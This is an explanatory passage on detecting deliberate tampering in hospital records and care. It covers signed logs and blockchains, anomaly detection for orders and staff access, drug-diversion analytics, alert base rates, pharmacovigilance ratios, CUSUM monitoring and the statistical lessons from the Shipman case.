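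### Would a blockchain do better?

A blockchain is a hash chain with copies at several organisations, which follow shared rules to agree on the next block of entries. The best-known example is Bitcoin, whose founding paper, published in 2008 under the name Satoshi Nakamoto, cites Haber and Stornetta. Researchers have since proposed blockchains for health records. *MedRec* (Azaria, Ekblaw and colleagues, 2016) left the records in each provider's database and used the blockchain to manage permissions and store hashes that could reveal changes.

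A blockchain shared among hospitals has little advantage over the practical alternative, a signed log with outside witnesses. No single hospital could rewrite the blockchain's history, because the other members hold copies, which makes it better than a log that one hospital keeps entirely to itself. But if a hospital sends its signed log's roots to three witnesses and somebody later alters an entry, the log will no longer match the root that each witness holds, just as an altered copy of a blockchain would no longer match the other members' copies. Both methods reveal the alteration, and both would preserve a false dose that somebody entered in the first place.

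A blockchain adds a way to agree on the order of entries without anyone in charge. This could be worthwhile if many organisations wrote to one shared record and none would accept another as its keeper. An inpatient chart doesn't meet these conditions, because one hospital writes nearly all of it and already decides what its EHR will accept.

Members of a blockchain check each new block automatically, while a witness might file away roots for years without comparing them with anything. Software can automate the witness's checks too, which costs much less than running a shared network with its own membership rules and keys. Hospitals also purge some data when retention periods end, which is hard to do when every member of a blockchain holds a copy, so designs such as MedRec keep the records themselves off the chain. They then depend on each hospital's own backups to recover an altered value,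 as an ordinary log does.

In 2016, Estonia's eHealth Foundation chose a system from the company Guardtime to protect health records. The system gathers hashes into Merkle trees and periodically publishes a code in newspapers. It therefore resembles Haber and Stornetta's time stamps more than Bitcoin, though Estonia is often cited as an example of a country that protects its health records with a blockchain.

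## Can software pick out the altered order or the suspicious user?

An audit trail can hold millions of entries, and in the Shipman and Cullen cases investigators read the decisive ones only after someone had named a suspect. Anomaly detection is an attempt to find such entries without starting from a suspect. A program checks every order or chart access and flags those that are improbable given past data and the patient's context.

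### How a program learns what is usual

Saria, Butte and Sheikh (2018), in *Better medicine through machine learning*, describe the method in two steps. The program uses historical data to estimate how likely each event is in a given context. It then flags a new event if

P(dose | context) < *t*,

where *t* is a small probability that the hospital chooses. Suppose that patients of similar age, weight and kidney function have received an infusion at an average of 10 units an hour, with a standard deviation of 2. An order for 20 lies (20 − 10) / 2 = 5 standard deviations above the average, and the program flags it. For a group of sicker patients who often need 20, the same order would be unremarkable. A pump's ward-wide dose limits can't make this distinction.

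The drawback is that an order can look abnormal only because the patient is unusual. *Evaluation of the feasibility of anomaly detection for dose management*, a study of dose records from PET scans, found that one of its better methods gave higher anomaly scores to patients whose build was far from average. Unusual but sensible treatment causes the same problem. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) warns that its program may report a missing drug when the doctor has prescribed an alternative.

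*Conditional Outlier Detection for Clinical Alerting* (Hauskrecht, Valko and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients to test whether a panel of experts agreed that improbable clinical decisions deserve an alert. The false-alert rate was reasonably low, and the experts were more likely to want an alert when the anomaly was stronger. These results are reassuring for gross errors, but less so for subtle changes, which are weak anomalies almost by definition, as is most legitimate variation in care.

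### Tests on real prescriptions

MedAware has the most published evaluations of any such system. Nagata, Tsuji and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions*, believe it was the first commercial product to use machine learning against prescription errors. Schiff and colleagues ran it on the records of 747,985 outpatients and checked 300 of the resulting 15,693 alerts against the patients' charts, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Screening for medication errors using an outlier detection system* (2017). About three-quarters of the alerts they checked pointed to a possible error. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a review of 22 studies by Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues (2026), reports that 56.2% of the valid alerts were of high value and 25.0% of low value. Roughly 43 of every 100 alerts were therefore both valid and of high value.

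These results measure how often MedAware's alerts were right, but not how many errors it missed, because all 300 charts came from patients with alerts.

Segal and colleagues then tested MedAware during live care on one ward of the Sheba Medical Center in Israel. Nagata and colleagues report that it analysed 78,017 prescriptions over 16 months and raised 282 alerts. Siwicki reports in *Sheba Medical Center validates machine learning-based meds decision support tech* that the ward's staff considered 89% of the alerts accurate and 80% clinically useful, and that 43% led to a changed order. Sixty percent of the alerts came after the drug had left the pharmacy, when the patient's condition had changed and the order no longer suited it. This is an advantage over a check that runs only at the moment of ordering.

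*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* reports that Sheba's older, rule-based system had produced about 100 times as many alerts. It also describes a study at two Boston medical centres, where the existing decision support would not have raised 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Rules detect only the problems that somebody anticipated, so it makes sense that a statistical method would find different ones.

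Few researchers have measured what such programs miss. In one study that Hêche and colleagues reviewed, Chin and colleagues had experts judge whether 596 prescriptions were justified. The software caught 56% to 79% of the unjustified ones and wrongly flagged 7% to 13% of the rest.

Unlike MedAware's evaluators, Nagata and colleagues explained their method in full. They used six years of prescriptions from Kyushu University Hospital in Japan to build a separate model for each of 21 oral drugs. Each model was a one-class support vector machine that used only the patient's age, weight and daily dose. It drew a boundary around about 99% of past prescriptions and classified anything outside as abnormal. Nobody had to label past prescriptions as right or wrong.

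The models flagged 27 of 31 wrong doses that the hospital's pharmacists had caught in 2019. This is a good result, but the sample was small. It also favoured the models, because people had already noticed every error and the typical overdose was nearly twice the maximum dose.

For a larger test, the researchers altered half of a set of ordinary prescriptions, doubling the maximum dose or cutting the minimum to a tenth. The models found 96.4% of the overdoses and 79.4% of the underdoses. For overdoses, 98.6% of the flags were correct, which implies that the models wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unaltered prescriptions. The share of correct flags was that high partly because half the test prescriptions were wrong. In the hospital's real data, wrong doses made up between 0.01% and 0.44% of prescriptions, depending on the drug. If one prescription in a thousand were an overdose, about one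 overdose flag in 15 from the same models would be correct.

### Why one model can score both 0.91 and 0.44

In *Predicting inpatient pharmacy order interventions using provider action data*, Balestra, Chen and colleagues tried to predict, without using the patient's medical record, which orders a pharmacist would have to correct. Their model used information about how the prescriber had been working, such as the number of patients and workstations in the past hour, the time of day and the type of drug. The theory was that busy and interrupted people make more mistakes.

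The data covered two weeks in July 2017 at a large urban hospital system. The researchers grouped orders that a prescriber had submitted together into batches, 5.6% of which needed a pharmacist's intervention. The model's area under the ROC curve was 0.91, which sounds excellent, but its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.44, which sounds poor.

An ROC curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every alarm threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen problem batch gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one. The area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

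A precision-recall curve replaces the false-alarm rate with precision, the share of flags that are right. ("Recall" is another name for sensitivity.) Here, guessing gives an area equal to the base rate, or about 0.06, so 0.44 is nearly eight times better than chance. The counts from the test data make the difference easier to see:

| Alarm threshold | Problem batches flagged | Problem batches missed | Good batches flagged | Share of flags that are right |
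|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 312 | 2 | 3,241 | 9% |
| Middle | 242 | 72 | 606 | 29% |
| High | 130 | 184 | 120 | 52% |

At the middle threshold, the model flagged 77% of the problem batches and 12% of the good ones. Because there were 16 good batches for every problem batch, it flagged about 2.5 good batches for each problem batch it caught, even though both rates look respectable on an ROC curve.

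The ROC area is largely unaffected by this imbalance, although Balestra and colleagues cite the imbalance as the reason it is high. With equal numbers of good and problem batches, the ROC area would stay about the same, but the precision-recall area would rise sharply.

The researchers proposed using the low threshold to let pharmacists skip the 35% of batches with the lowest risk scores, since only two of those needed correction. This could save a lot of work, but it would also remove a human check from those batches based on a model that predicts honest mistakes. A hospital worried about tampering should hesitate to do this.

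Other studies show a wider gap between ROC area and precision. One model in the Hêche review predicted corrections to doses of a steroid with an ROC area of 0.92 and found 95% of them, but only 1.3% of its flags were right. Another model used 5.8 million orders to predict which ones prescribers would cancel as mistakes. It had an ROC area of 0.80 but a precision-recall area of 0.06.

More recent studies have not settled the question. In a 2025 Strasbourg study of about two million records, software predicted pharmacists' interventions with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83. It identified 46% of the interventions, and the published scores imply that nearly 80% of its flags were correct. In a smaller 2025 study of orthopaedic patients in Taiyuan, China, software identified 80% of unsuitable prescriptions. This was one of the few studies to continue into live use, and Hêche and colleagues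 report shorter hospital stays and lower costs during that phase.

Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is the least helpful measure for rare events. If 10 orders in a million are altered, a program that never flags anything is 99.999% accurate. *Detection of rare medical events in electronic health records using machine learning* (Gebeyehu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 117 studies and found that only three had considered what false alarms and misses would mean for patients. In the median study, the rare event made up 7.9% of cases. Even the rarest event, at 0.045% of cases, was 45 times as common as the altered orders in this example.

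### Fabricated data and the missing test

All the studies described so far looked for errors. Their examples of bad orders were orders that pharmacists had corrected, prescribers had cancelled, experts had rejected or researchers had invented. None tested the software on orders that somebody had changed on purpose.

This gap matters because tampering may not look like a mistake. A typing error can produce an absurd dose, but someone who wants to deceive has a reason to keep the record plausible. A model trained on pharmacists' corrections learns to detect the kinds of problems pharmacists already notice. Long-running tampering creates another problem because it becomes part of the training data. A model trained on prescriptions from Practice Fusion's customers between 2014 and 2019 would have treated the influence of the paid alerts as normal practice.

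*Anomaly Detection Algorithm for Real-World Data and Evidence in Clinical Research* (Churová, Vyškovský and colleagues, 2021) describes a program meant to find deliberate fabrication, as well as carelessness and systematic error, in patient registries, which collect data for research. The program calculates the average record and measures how far each patient's record is from it in several ways. A data manager then checks any record that is too far from the average by any of these measures.

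The researchers tested the program on real records in which they had replaced some values with extreme or rare ones, not on known fabrications. They altered 22 records in a registry of 405 patients and 7 in a registry of 29. In the smaller registry, which they used as the independent test, the program found 6 of the 7 altered records (85.7% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 6 of the 22 unaltered ones (72.7% specificity). With only 7 altered records, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. The researchers had also used the same 29 records to choose the best combination of measures, so these figures are probably too high.

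The larger problem is that the test only showed the program can find values far outside the usual range. Someone inventing a patient's blood pressure would be unlikely to choose such a value, so the study's question about fabrication remains open.

A test on unaltered, real-world records gave less encouraging results. In *Unsupervised anomaly detection of implausible electronic health records*, Röchner and Rothlauf (2023) applied two methods to 21,104 records from a German cancer registry and asked medical experts to review the most anomalous ones. The experts judged 28% of these implausible, compared with 8% of a random sample, so a reviewer would find 3.5 times as many implausible records by checking those the software ranked as most anomalous as by checking the same number at random. In the random sample, though, the two methods caught only 22% and 26% of the records that the experts considered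 implausible.

The experts could judge whether a record made medical sense, but not whether it was true. Men do get breast cancer, for example, though rarely, so an improbable record can be accurate. A false record of a common cancer in a patient of typical age would pass both the software and the experts. Finding it would take evidence from outside the registry, such as the original pathology report.

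### Watching the user instead of the order

A set of events can be suspicious even when each one is ordinary. *A Taxonomic Framework Based on Machine Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* calls this a collective anomaly. A single withdrawal of a painkiller is routine, but a nurse who withdraws far more than colleagues with similar patients may warrant investigation. Programs that monitor behaviour therefore group events by user.

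Staff normally open the charts of patients they are treating. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* treats access as abnormal if the employee has no responsibility for the patient. Cullen's chart access at Somerset fits this description.

*Enhancing healthcare information security through VAE-driven anomaly detection in EHR access patterns* (Iqbal, Raoof and colleagues, 2026) tests a program that looks for access across departments, access outside working hours and unusually heavy use of records. A neural network learns to compress ordinary log entries and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar entries badly, so the program uses the size of the error as the anomaly score. The program's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.93 out of 1.

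That score comes from synthetic logs. The researchers' assumptions defined both normal work and misuse, so the two may be easier to separate than in a hospital, where staff cover for colleagues, give advice on other wards and follow up patients who have moved. Iqbal and colleagues acknowledge that tests on real audit logs are rare. The earlier framework study also used simulated logs.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme, flags doctors whose prescribing falls in the top quarter for their specialty and state, according to *A Multi-Indicator Concentration Index for Primary-Care Reimbursement Analytics*. The rule is easy to understand, but it flags about a quarter of doctors whether or not any of them has done something wrong. Hospital software can make narrower comparisons. *Perioperative Opioid Usage Monitoring and Waste* describes a program that compares how much unused opioid each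 clinician discards with what peers discard in similar cases.

The hospitals that Knight and colleagues studied relied on simpler reports, monthly for unusual drug use and daily for cabinet discrepancies, along with tips from coworkers. Together these had exposed 22 nurses who stole drugs, but often slowly. In one case, the software that the researchers were testing raised its first flag 579 days before the hospital began to investigate.

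*Dispensing compared with charting.* That software, Flowlytics, accounts for every dose that leaves a drug cabinet:

missing amount = dispensed − given − discarded − returned.

If a nurse takes out 10 mg, charts 6 mg as given, discards 2 mg and returns nothing, 2 mg is missing. The program also checks for long delays in discarding leftover drug, cabinet access by employees who have not clocked in, and heavy dispensing to patients who report little pain. These comparisons use data from up to five systems, including the EHR, the cabinets and the staff time clock.

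Knight and colleagues ran the program on 27.9 million past transactions from ten hospitals, without telling the analysts which nurses had been caught. It flagged all 22 of those nurses earlier than the hospitals had, by a median of 74 days and a mean of 160. Early in the project, the analysis also led two health systems to several thefts in the sample data. This is some of the strongest evidence in the field that software can find deliberate acts, because drug thieves often falsify the chart to hide what they took.

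The researchers had no list of proven thefts large enough to train the program, so they labelled transactions as high-risk if they fell in the top 2% on a risk scale. The study's reported sensitivity of 96.6% and specificity of 95.9% therefore measure how well the program reproduced that label, not how often it recognised theft.

The date of the first flag is also a lenient test. If the program flagged 2% of the 27.9 million transactions, it would have produced about 558,000 flags, an average of about 27 for each of the 20,796 clinicians in the data. Most honest nurses would then have had an early flag too. A hospital would need to know how many honest nurses ranked as high as the thieves, because investigators took 4 to 20 hours to check one clinician's records by hand.

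### Ten altered orders in a million

The same arithmetic applies to checking orders. Suppose the detector from the earlier example, with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-alarm rate, has to find 10 altered orders among 1,000,000 instead of 100,000. It still flags 9 of them, but it also flags about 10,000 unaltered orders, so only about one alert in 1,112 (0.09%) is for an altered order.

Now suppose that a second check, with the same error rates, examines only the flagged orders, and that a third examines whatever the second one flags. If the checks make their mistakes independently, the numbers fall quickly:

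| Checks that flag the order | Altered orders | Honest orders | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
| Two | 8.1 | 100 | 7.5% |
| Three | 7.3 | 1 | 88% |

Each time a check flags an order, the odds that the order is altered rise 90-fold, which is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate (0.90 / 0.01). The odds start at about 1 to 100,000 and become roughly 1 to 1,111 after one flag, 1 to 12 after two, and 7 to 1 after three.

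However, the hospital misses more altered orders if it investigates only those that every check flags. On average, it misses about two of the ten with two checks and nearly three with three. If it instead investigated any order that either of two checks flags, it would catch 9.9 of the ten on average, but with about 19,900 false alarms.

The result in this example depends mostly on the two checks being independent, which is hard to achieve. Two programs that both compare the dose with the patient's weight will both flag an honest order for a very heavy patient. If the second check repeats half of the first one's false alarms, 5,000 honest orders remain beside the 8.1 altered ones, and only 0.16% of the flags are real. A better second check would use different evidence, for example by comparing the order with the pump log or the patient's laboratory results. Even then, both checks could flag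 honest orders for patients who are unusual in every respect.

Searching for suspicious people starts with better odds than searching for suspicious orders. The three health systems that supplied the 22 known thefts had 11,541 nursing staff in the data, so about one in 500 was a known thief. A detector with the same 90% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate, applied to people, would flag 20 thieves and 115 honest nurses, so one flag in seven would be correct. However, drug theft is probably far more common than dose tampering, and falsely accusing a nurse does more damage than needlessly questioning an order.

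The number of alerts also affects how carefully people review them. At five minutes each, 10,009 alerts would take 834 hours. Few hospitals would pay for that, and reviewers who had found nothing in their first thousand alerts would probably start to skim. If they read only one in ten carefully, they would catch about one of the nine altered orders the detector flagged. The hospital would then catch about 9% of all altered orders, even though the detector flags 90% of them.

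Clinicians already override many ordinary medication alerts. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* cites a systematic review in which they overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts, depending on the study. Between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides were appropriate, so clinicians dismissed some warnings that were right. Many evaluations of anomaly detection don't show whether clinicians would heed its alerts more often. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, for instance, tested a program on past cases and did not measure alert fatigue.

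A hospital can reduce the burden by running the second check automatically before anyone gets an alert. In the example, this leaves 108 alerts and nine hours of review. The hospital can also send the alerts to a pharmacist who has time to investigate, instead of interrupting a prescriber. The pharmacist can then review the potentially most harmful orders first.

Many false alarms about tampering would still be useful because they may catch dangerous mistakes, which is why most alerts at Sheba were useful. The pharmacist corrects the dose in either case and does not need to decide on the spot whether the error was deliberate. The hospital should still keep each corrected order linked to the account that entered it, because one odd dose will usually pass as a mistake, and only a series from the same account may give anyone reason to investigate.

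## What can pharmacovigilance and outcome monitoring detect, and how soon?

If an altered order gets past the pharmacist, the software and the nurse, any harm it causes the patient is still evidence. Pharmacovigilance means collecting and analyzing reports and data to find harms from medicines in use. Outcome monitoring means counting deaths or complications in a group of patients and comparing the count with the number expected. Regulators and hospitals use these methods mainly to find unsafe drugs and poor care. They could also reveal tampering, because a false entry in the chart doesn't change what happened to the patient.

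### Comparing reports of suspected harm

Much of pharmacovigilance starts with spontaneous reports, which clinicians, patients and companies send to a regulator when they suspect that a medicine caused harm. The reports alone can't show how risky a drug is, because nobody reports the patients who took it and came to no harm. Analysts therefore check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of a drug's reports. This example uses invented counts:

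| | Severe bleeding | All other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | *a* = 30 | *b* = 270 | 300 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 400 | *d* = 19,600 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of drug A's reports that mention severe bleeding by the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] / [*c*/(*c* + *d*)] = (30/300) / (400/20,000) = 5.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares odds instead of shares:

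ROR = *ad*/*bc* = (30 × 19,600) / (270 × 400) ≈ 5.4.

The 95% confidence interval for the ROR runs from about 3.7 to 8.0, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But if drug A is a blood thinner, a high ratio is normal because bleeding is its best-known side effect.

Tampering at one hospital would barely move these national figures. Five extra cases of bleeding would raise the PRR from 5 to 5.7, and nothing in the ratio would point to the hospital. To find a site, a device or a software version, analysts would have to put it in the rows of the table in place of the drug. Suppose they sort the same 300 reports about drug A by the software on the pump that delivered it:

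| Pump software | Severe bleeding | All other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 7 | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Other versions | 18 | 242 | 260 |

The PRR is now (12/40) / (18/260), or 4.3, and the ROR is 5.8, with a confidence interval from 2.5 to 13.2. Every report concerns the same drug, so its ordinary side effects appear in both rows and can't explain the difference. The analysts now have a particular version to examine, though the difference may have an innocent cause. For instance, version 7 may run mainly on pumps in intensive care, where patients bleed more often anyway.

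This works only if each report gives the hospital, the pump model, the versions of its software and drug library, and the time of the dose. A nurse who reports a bleed is unlikely to know the software version, but the hospital could add it from the equipment department's inventory. Using the inventory also avoids relying on the pump for information about itself.

Even with perfect reports, both ratios compare shares, so they can't reveal a rise in every kind of harm at once. If a hospital's reports about a drug triple from 40 to 120, and the bleeding reports among them triple from 4 to 12, bleeding still makes up 10% of the total. To notice that rise, analysts need a denominator, such as the number of doses the hospital gave.

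### The FDA's database of device reports

In the United States, reports about pumps, monitors and other devices go to the FDA's Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience database, or MAUDE. *Prevalence and root causes of operating room fires in the United States* notes that MAUDE can't show how common an event is, because many events go unreported.

It doesn't contain denominators either. *Real-World Medical Device Reports of SpaceOAR Hydrogel Spacer*, a study of a gel used in radiotherapy, had to use yearly sales figures from the manufacturer. A hospital is better placed than the FDA because it can count its own infusions from pharmacy records.

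Under-reporting affects the ratios less if it is even. If staff report one in ten harms of every kind, all four counts in the table shrink by the same proportion and the PRR stays near 5, though it is less certain with fewer reports. Uneven reporting distorts the PRR. *Device and Patient-Related Complications of Renal Denervation for Uncontrolled Hypertension* lists "stimulated reporting" among MAUDE's limitations, along with possible duplicates. For example, a safety warning in the news may prompt clinicians to report events they would otherwise have ignored, which raises the ratio without any change in risk.

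Comparing two devices is also difficult. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* warns that differences in time on the market, number of procedures and manufacturers' reporting habits all affect the comparison. The study sorted reports by keyword search without accounting for negation, so a report that a patient had *not* had a stroke could count as a stroke.

Manufacturers submit 96.6% of MAUDE reports, according to *Cochlear Implant Complications and Outcomes*. This is reasonable for malfunctions, because the manufacturer can examine the device. It would be a serious weakness if a supplier had deliberately altered its own software, as Practice Fusion did with its paid alerts, because most reports would then come from the company with the most to lose from reporting.

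Reports about software need to be especially detailed, but they are often poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, published in 2025, examined reports about AI-based devices that the FDA had authorised from 2010 through 2023. Much of the information was missing, some columns were empty, and many of the remaining entries were inaccurate, vague or misleading. Analysts could not rely on such reports to single out one software version.

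The delay before a report is hard to put a limit on, because someone first has to suspect the medicine or the device. The missing thyroid alerts in Boston went unnoticed for more than three years, so during that time nobody knew there was a problem to report.

### Adding up the evidence patient by patient

A hospital with its own outcome data doesn't have to wait for reports. It can follow every patient in a group, such as everyone who receives a certain drug, and update a running total after each one. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, recommend a risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, for this purpose. The total after patient *t* is

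*X*ₜ = max(0, *X*ₜ₋₁ + *m*ₜ),

where the score *m*ₜ is

ln[*R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)] if the patient has the event, such as death or a severe bleed, and

ln[1/(1 − *p* + *Rp*)] if the patient does not.

Here *p* is the patient's expected risk of the event, which a statistical model estimates from facts such as age and diagnosis. The odds of the event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, or *p*/(1 − *p*). *R* is the factor by which these odds rise in the change the hospital wants to detect, and 2 is a common choice.

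Each score compares how likely the patient's outcome is at a raised risk with how likely it is at the usual risk. If the odds have risen *R*-fold, the patient's risk of the event is *Rp*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*) instead of *p*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives *R*/(1 − *p* + *Rp*), which is how many times more likely the event is at the raised risk. For a patient without the event, dividing the two probabilities of no event gives the other fraction. Because the scores are logarithms of these fractions, the hospital can add them across patients instead of multiplying the fractions.

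With *p* = 0.02 and *R* = 2, each event adds 0.673 to the total and each patient without one subtracts 0.020, so 34 uneventful patients cancel one event. Normally only one patient in 50 has an event, so the total keeps falling back to zero.

Suppose the hospital investigates when the total reaches 4.5. If something doubles the odds, the risk rises from 2% to 3.9%, and the average step per patient becomes

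0.039 × 0.673 − 0.961 × 0.020 ≈ 0.0074.

At that rate the total reaches 4.5 after roughly 600 patients, about 24 of whom will have had the event, where the hospital would normally expect 12. A ward that treats 50 such patients a month would take a year to reach 600, and a group of hospitals that treats 600 a month would take one month. These are averages, and a run of events could trigger the signal much sooner.

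The same calculation for other risks shows that detection depends mainly on the number of events:

| Usual risk of the event | Patients needed | Events by then | Events normally expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11,700 | 23 | 12 |
| 2% | 610 | 24 | 12 |
| 10% | 150 | 27 | 15 |

A hospital can detect a problem sooner by monitoring events that are more common than death. For a blood thinner, these could include abnormal clotting tests or use of the drug that reverses its effect. Such events also tend to appear earlier in the illness, when staff may still be able to help the patient.

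Larger effects are quicker to detect. If the odds rose fivefold, the same chart would signal after about 100 patients and nine events. The average effect shrinks if a chart combines patients who received the altered treatment with many who didn't, so a hospital should group patients by shared factors such as drug, ward or pump model.

### Choosing when to raise the alarm

A running total of chance events will eventually cross any limit, even if nothing is wrong. Raising the limit makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. In the example with a 2% risk and a limit of 4.5, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every 14,000 patients. Steiner and Woodall's charts for patients with a 5% risk used a limit of 2.9, which produced a false alarm roughly every 1,300 patients.

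Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring of clinical*, outcomes, measured the trade-off for a maternity unit in Bristol. They monitored low Apgar scores, a sign that a newborn is in poor condition five minutes after birth. Among first-time mothers the usual rate was 0.6%, and the chart looked for a 50% increase in the odds:

| Limit | Average deliveries before a false alarm | Average deliveries before a real rise is detected |
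|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1,730 | 710 |
| 1.5 | 4,420 | 1,300 |

Sibanda and Sibanda chose the lower limit because the event was rare and they did not want to miss a return to the unit's earlier, worse rate. When they applied the chart to births in 2005, it signalled at the 755th delivery, after seven low scores when about 4.5 would have been usual. An excess that small could easily be due to chance. They advise checking that the data are accurate before looking for any other cause.

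The CUSUM's floor at zero matters because nobody knows when tampering might begin. An older chart, popular with surgeons, subtracts observed deaths from expected deaths and has no floor. A unit with good results builds up a positive total, and a later run of deaths may only cancel it. Steiner and Woodall simulated six deaths in a row after 93 ordinary patients. All of the CUSUMs then exceeded their limits, but only 32% of the older charts did.

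However, the older chart is easier to read, and Steiner and Woodall suggest displaying it while a CUSUM runs in the background. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, also argue that surgeons without statistical training must be able to understand the chart.

The sequential probability ratio test is a close relative of the CUSUM. It adds up the same kind of scores without a floor and has two limits. At the upper one, the hospital concludes that the risk has risen, and at the lower one that it has not. If *α* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm and *β* the acceptable chance of missing a real rise, the limits are approximately

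ln[(1 − *β*)/*α*] and ln[*β*/(1 − *α*)].

*Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system* used an *α* of 0.05 and a *β* of 0.10, for which these formulas give limits of 2.89 and −2.25. The researchers applied the test to 23,020 past heart bypass admissions in Massachusetts. Over 83 hospital-years, it flagged six cases of unusually high mortality, compared with five in the state's public reports. A test that stops when it reaches a conclusion suits a single question, such as whether a new operation is safe. The CUSUM is better suited to a hospital that has to watch for tampering indefinitely, because it in effect starts a new test each time its total returns to zero.

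### When would monitoring have flagged Shipman?

Linda Reynolds became suspicious of Shipman in 1998 after comparing three months of cremation forms. Statisticians later calculated how much earlier a systematic comparison could have raised suspicion. *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) describes how Richard Baker compared the death certificates that Shipman signed with the number expected from other local doctors. By 1998, the estimated number of excess deaths among patients aged 65 or over was 175 for women and 49 for men. Baker published this analysis in 2001, and in 2002 the Shipman Inquiry confirmed almost exactly that number of victims in this age group.

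Baker's comparison covered patients who died at home or in Shipman's practice. Shipman could falsify the cause of death and the medical history, but not the fact that the patient had died.

In 2003 Spiegelhalter and three colleagues applied a risk-adjusted sequential test to data from Shipman's practice. The test suggested that he was "theoretically detectable" at the end of 1985, 13 years before his arrest. He had killed about 64 people by then, but at least 150 of the victims confirmed by the inquiry died later.

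The alarm is theoretical because nobody had data on death rates among individual family doctors' patients at the time. It was also unclear how many innocent doctors the same test would flag. The inquiry asked a team at Imperial College London to find out, using data from 1993 onwards. Annual death rates among patients varied more than 30-fold between doctors, even after adjusting for patients' ages, so the team had to allow for differences between practices that the data did not explain.

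Twelve of the 1,009 doctors in the study, including Shipman, crossed the limit between 1993 and 1999. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their high death rates. If the same share of the 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales had crossed the limit, the authorities would have had to investigate nearly 300 innocent doctors.

This result is still useful because a list of 12 is short enough to check by hand, and investigators can quickly confirm whether a large number of care-home patients explains a signal. Spiegelhalter and Best recommend using the chart as a screening tool and following each signal with a cautious investigation in several stages.

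Monitoring became harder when the government proposed to register patients with practices instead of individual doctors. If one doctor's death rate doubles in a practice of five doctors with equal numbers of patients, the practice's rate rises by only a fifth. Hospitals face the same difficulty because several doctors and nurses usually treat each patient.

*Monitoring time to event in registry data using CUSUMs* (Tran, Kvaløy and Kørner, 2026) describes a method that could help when the cause of death is missing or unreliable. It monitors how far the death rate among patients with a disease exceeds that of similar people in the general population. For example, if similar people would have 20 deaths in a year and the patients have 50, the excess is 30, whatever causes the death certificates list. The method also adjusts for known risk factors, such as cancer stage.

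Tran and colleagues applied their chart to Norwegian cancer data, not to suspected tampering, but the two sources of delay they found would matter in both cases. Many registries record outcomes late, and a change that affects only new patients takes longer to appear than one that affects everybody already under observation.

### England's mortality alerts

Imperial College London has run a national alert system since 2007, partly as a result of its research for the Shipman Inquiry. Each month, Imperial uses cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts to compare deaths with expected deaths for 122 diagnoses and procedures at England's acute hospital trusts, the public organisations that run general hospitals. If a death rate is too high for too long, Imperial writes to the trust's chief executive and informs the Care Quality Commission, the national regulator.

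Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, counted 860 alerts between April 2007 and October 2016. The team sent 654 of them to trusts and withheld the rest, for example because they involved very few deaths or repeated a recent alert. Blood poisoning was the most common subject.

The researchers then examined the regulator's files on 204 alerts from 2011 to 2013, of which the regulator had pursued 154. In 106 of those, or 69%, the trusts found care that they could improve, such as late antibiotics or poor monitoring of fluids. In 38, or 25%, the trusts thought the failings might have affected patients' outcomes. Half of the investigations found problems with coding, the way hospitals classify diagnoses for statistics.

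Those results make the alerts look accurate, but the trusts investigated themselves, and there was no comparison group. A careful review of 24 patients' notes, the median number per alert, might find something to improve in almost any hospital. The study sorted the explanations into care, coding and patient mix, so it can't show whether any trust considered a deliberate act.

The alerts were slow. Letters went out a median of 15 weeks after the death rate crossed the limit, and the regulator closed its cases a median of 23 weeks after the letters. The two delays add up to about nine months, on top of the time the deaths took to accumulate.

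Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, studied death rates before and after 172 of these alerts. In the year before an alert, observed deaths rose from an average of 2.4 a month to 3.8, while expected deaths stayed near 1.9. The differences add up to about 12 or 13 more deaths than expected per alert. Some of that excess is probably due to chance, because the system selects the months when the figures are high.

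The relative risk of death fell by 61% over the nine months after an alert. The letter sent to the hospital cannot explain most of this fall, because the risk had already dropped by 38% in the month after the alert, before the letter arrived. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one.

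Some of the alerts are also due to chance. The team sets each limit so that a chart has a 0.1% probability of a false alarm in a year. With 135 trusts and 122 conditions, that means about 16 false alarms a year, or 49 over three years. The system produced 255 alerts in the three years of the study, so up to 19% of them may have been due to chance.

The regulator's own monitoring had an even larger problem of this kind. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, describe a system that could scan about 200,000 charts at once. They chose a strict alert threshold to keep false alarms below about 10% of all alarms, and staff still checked each alert before contacting a hospital. They pursued 42 of the 85 alerts in the year from August 2007.

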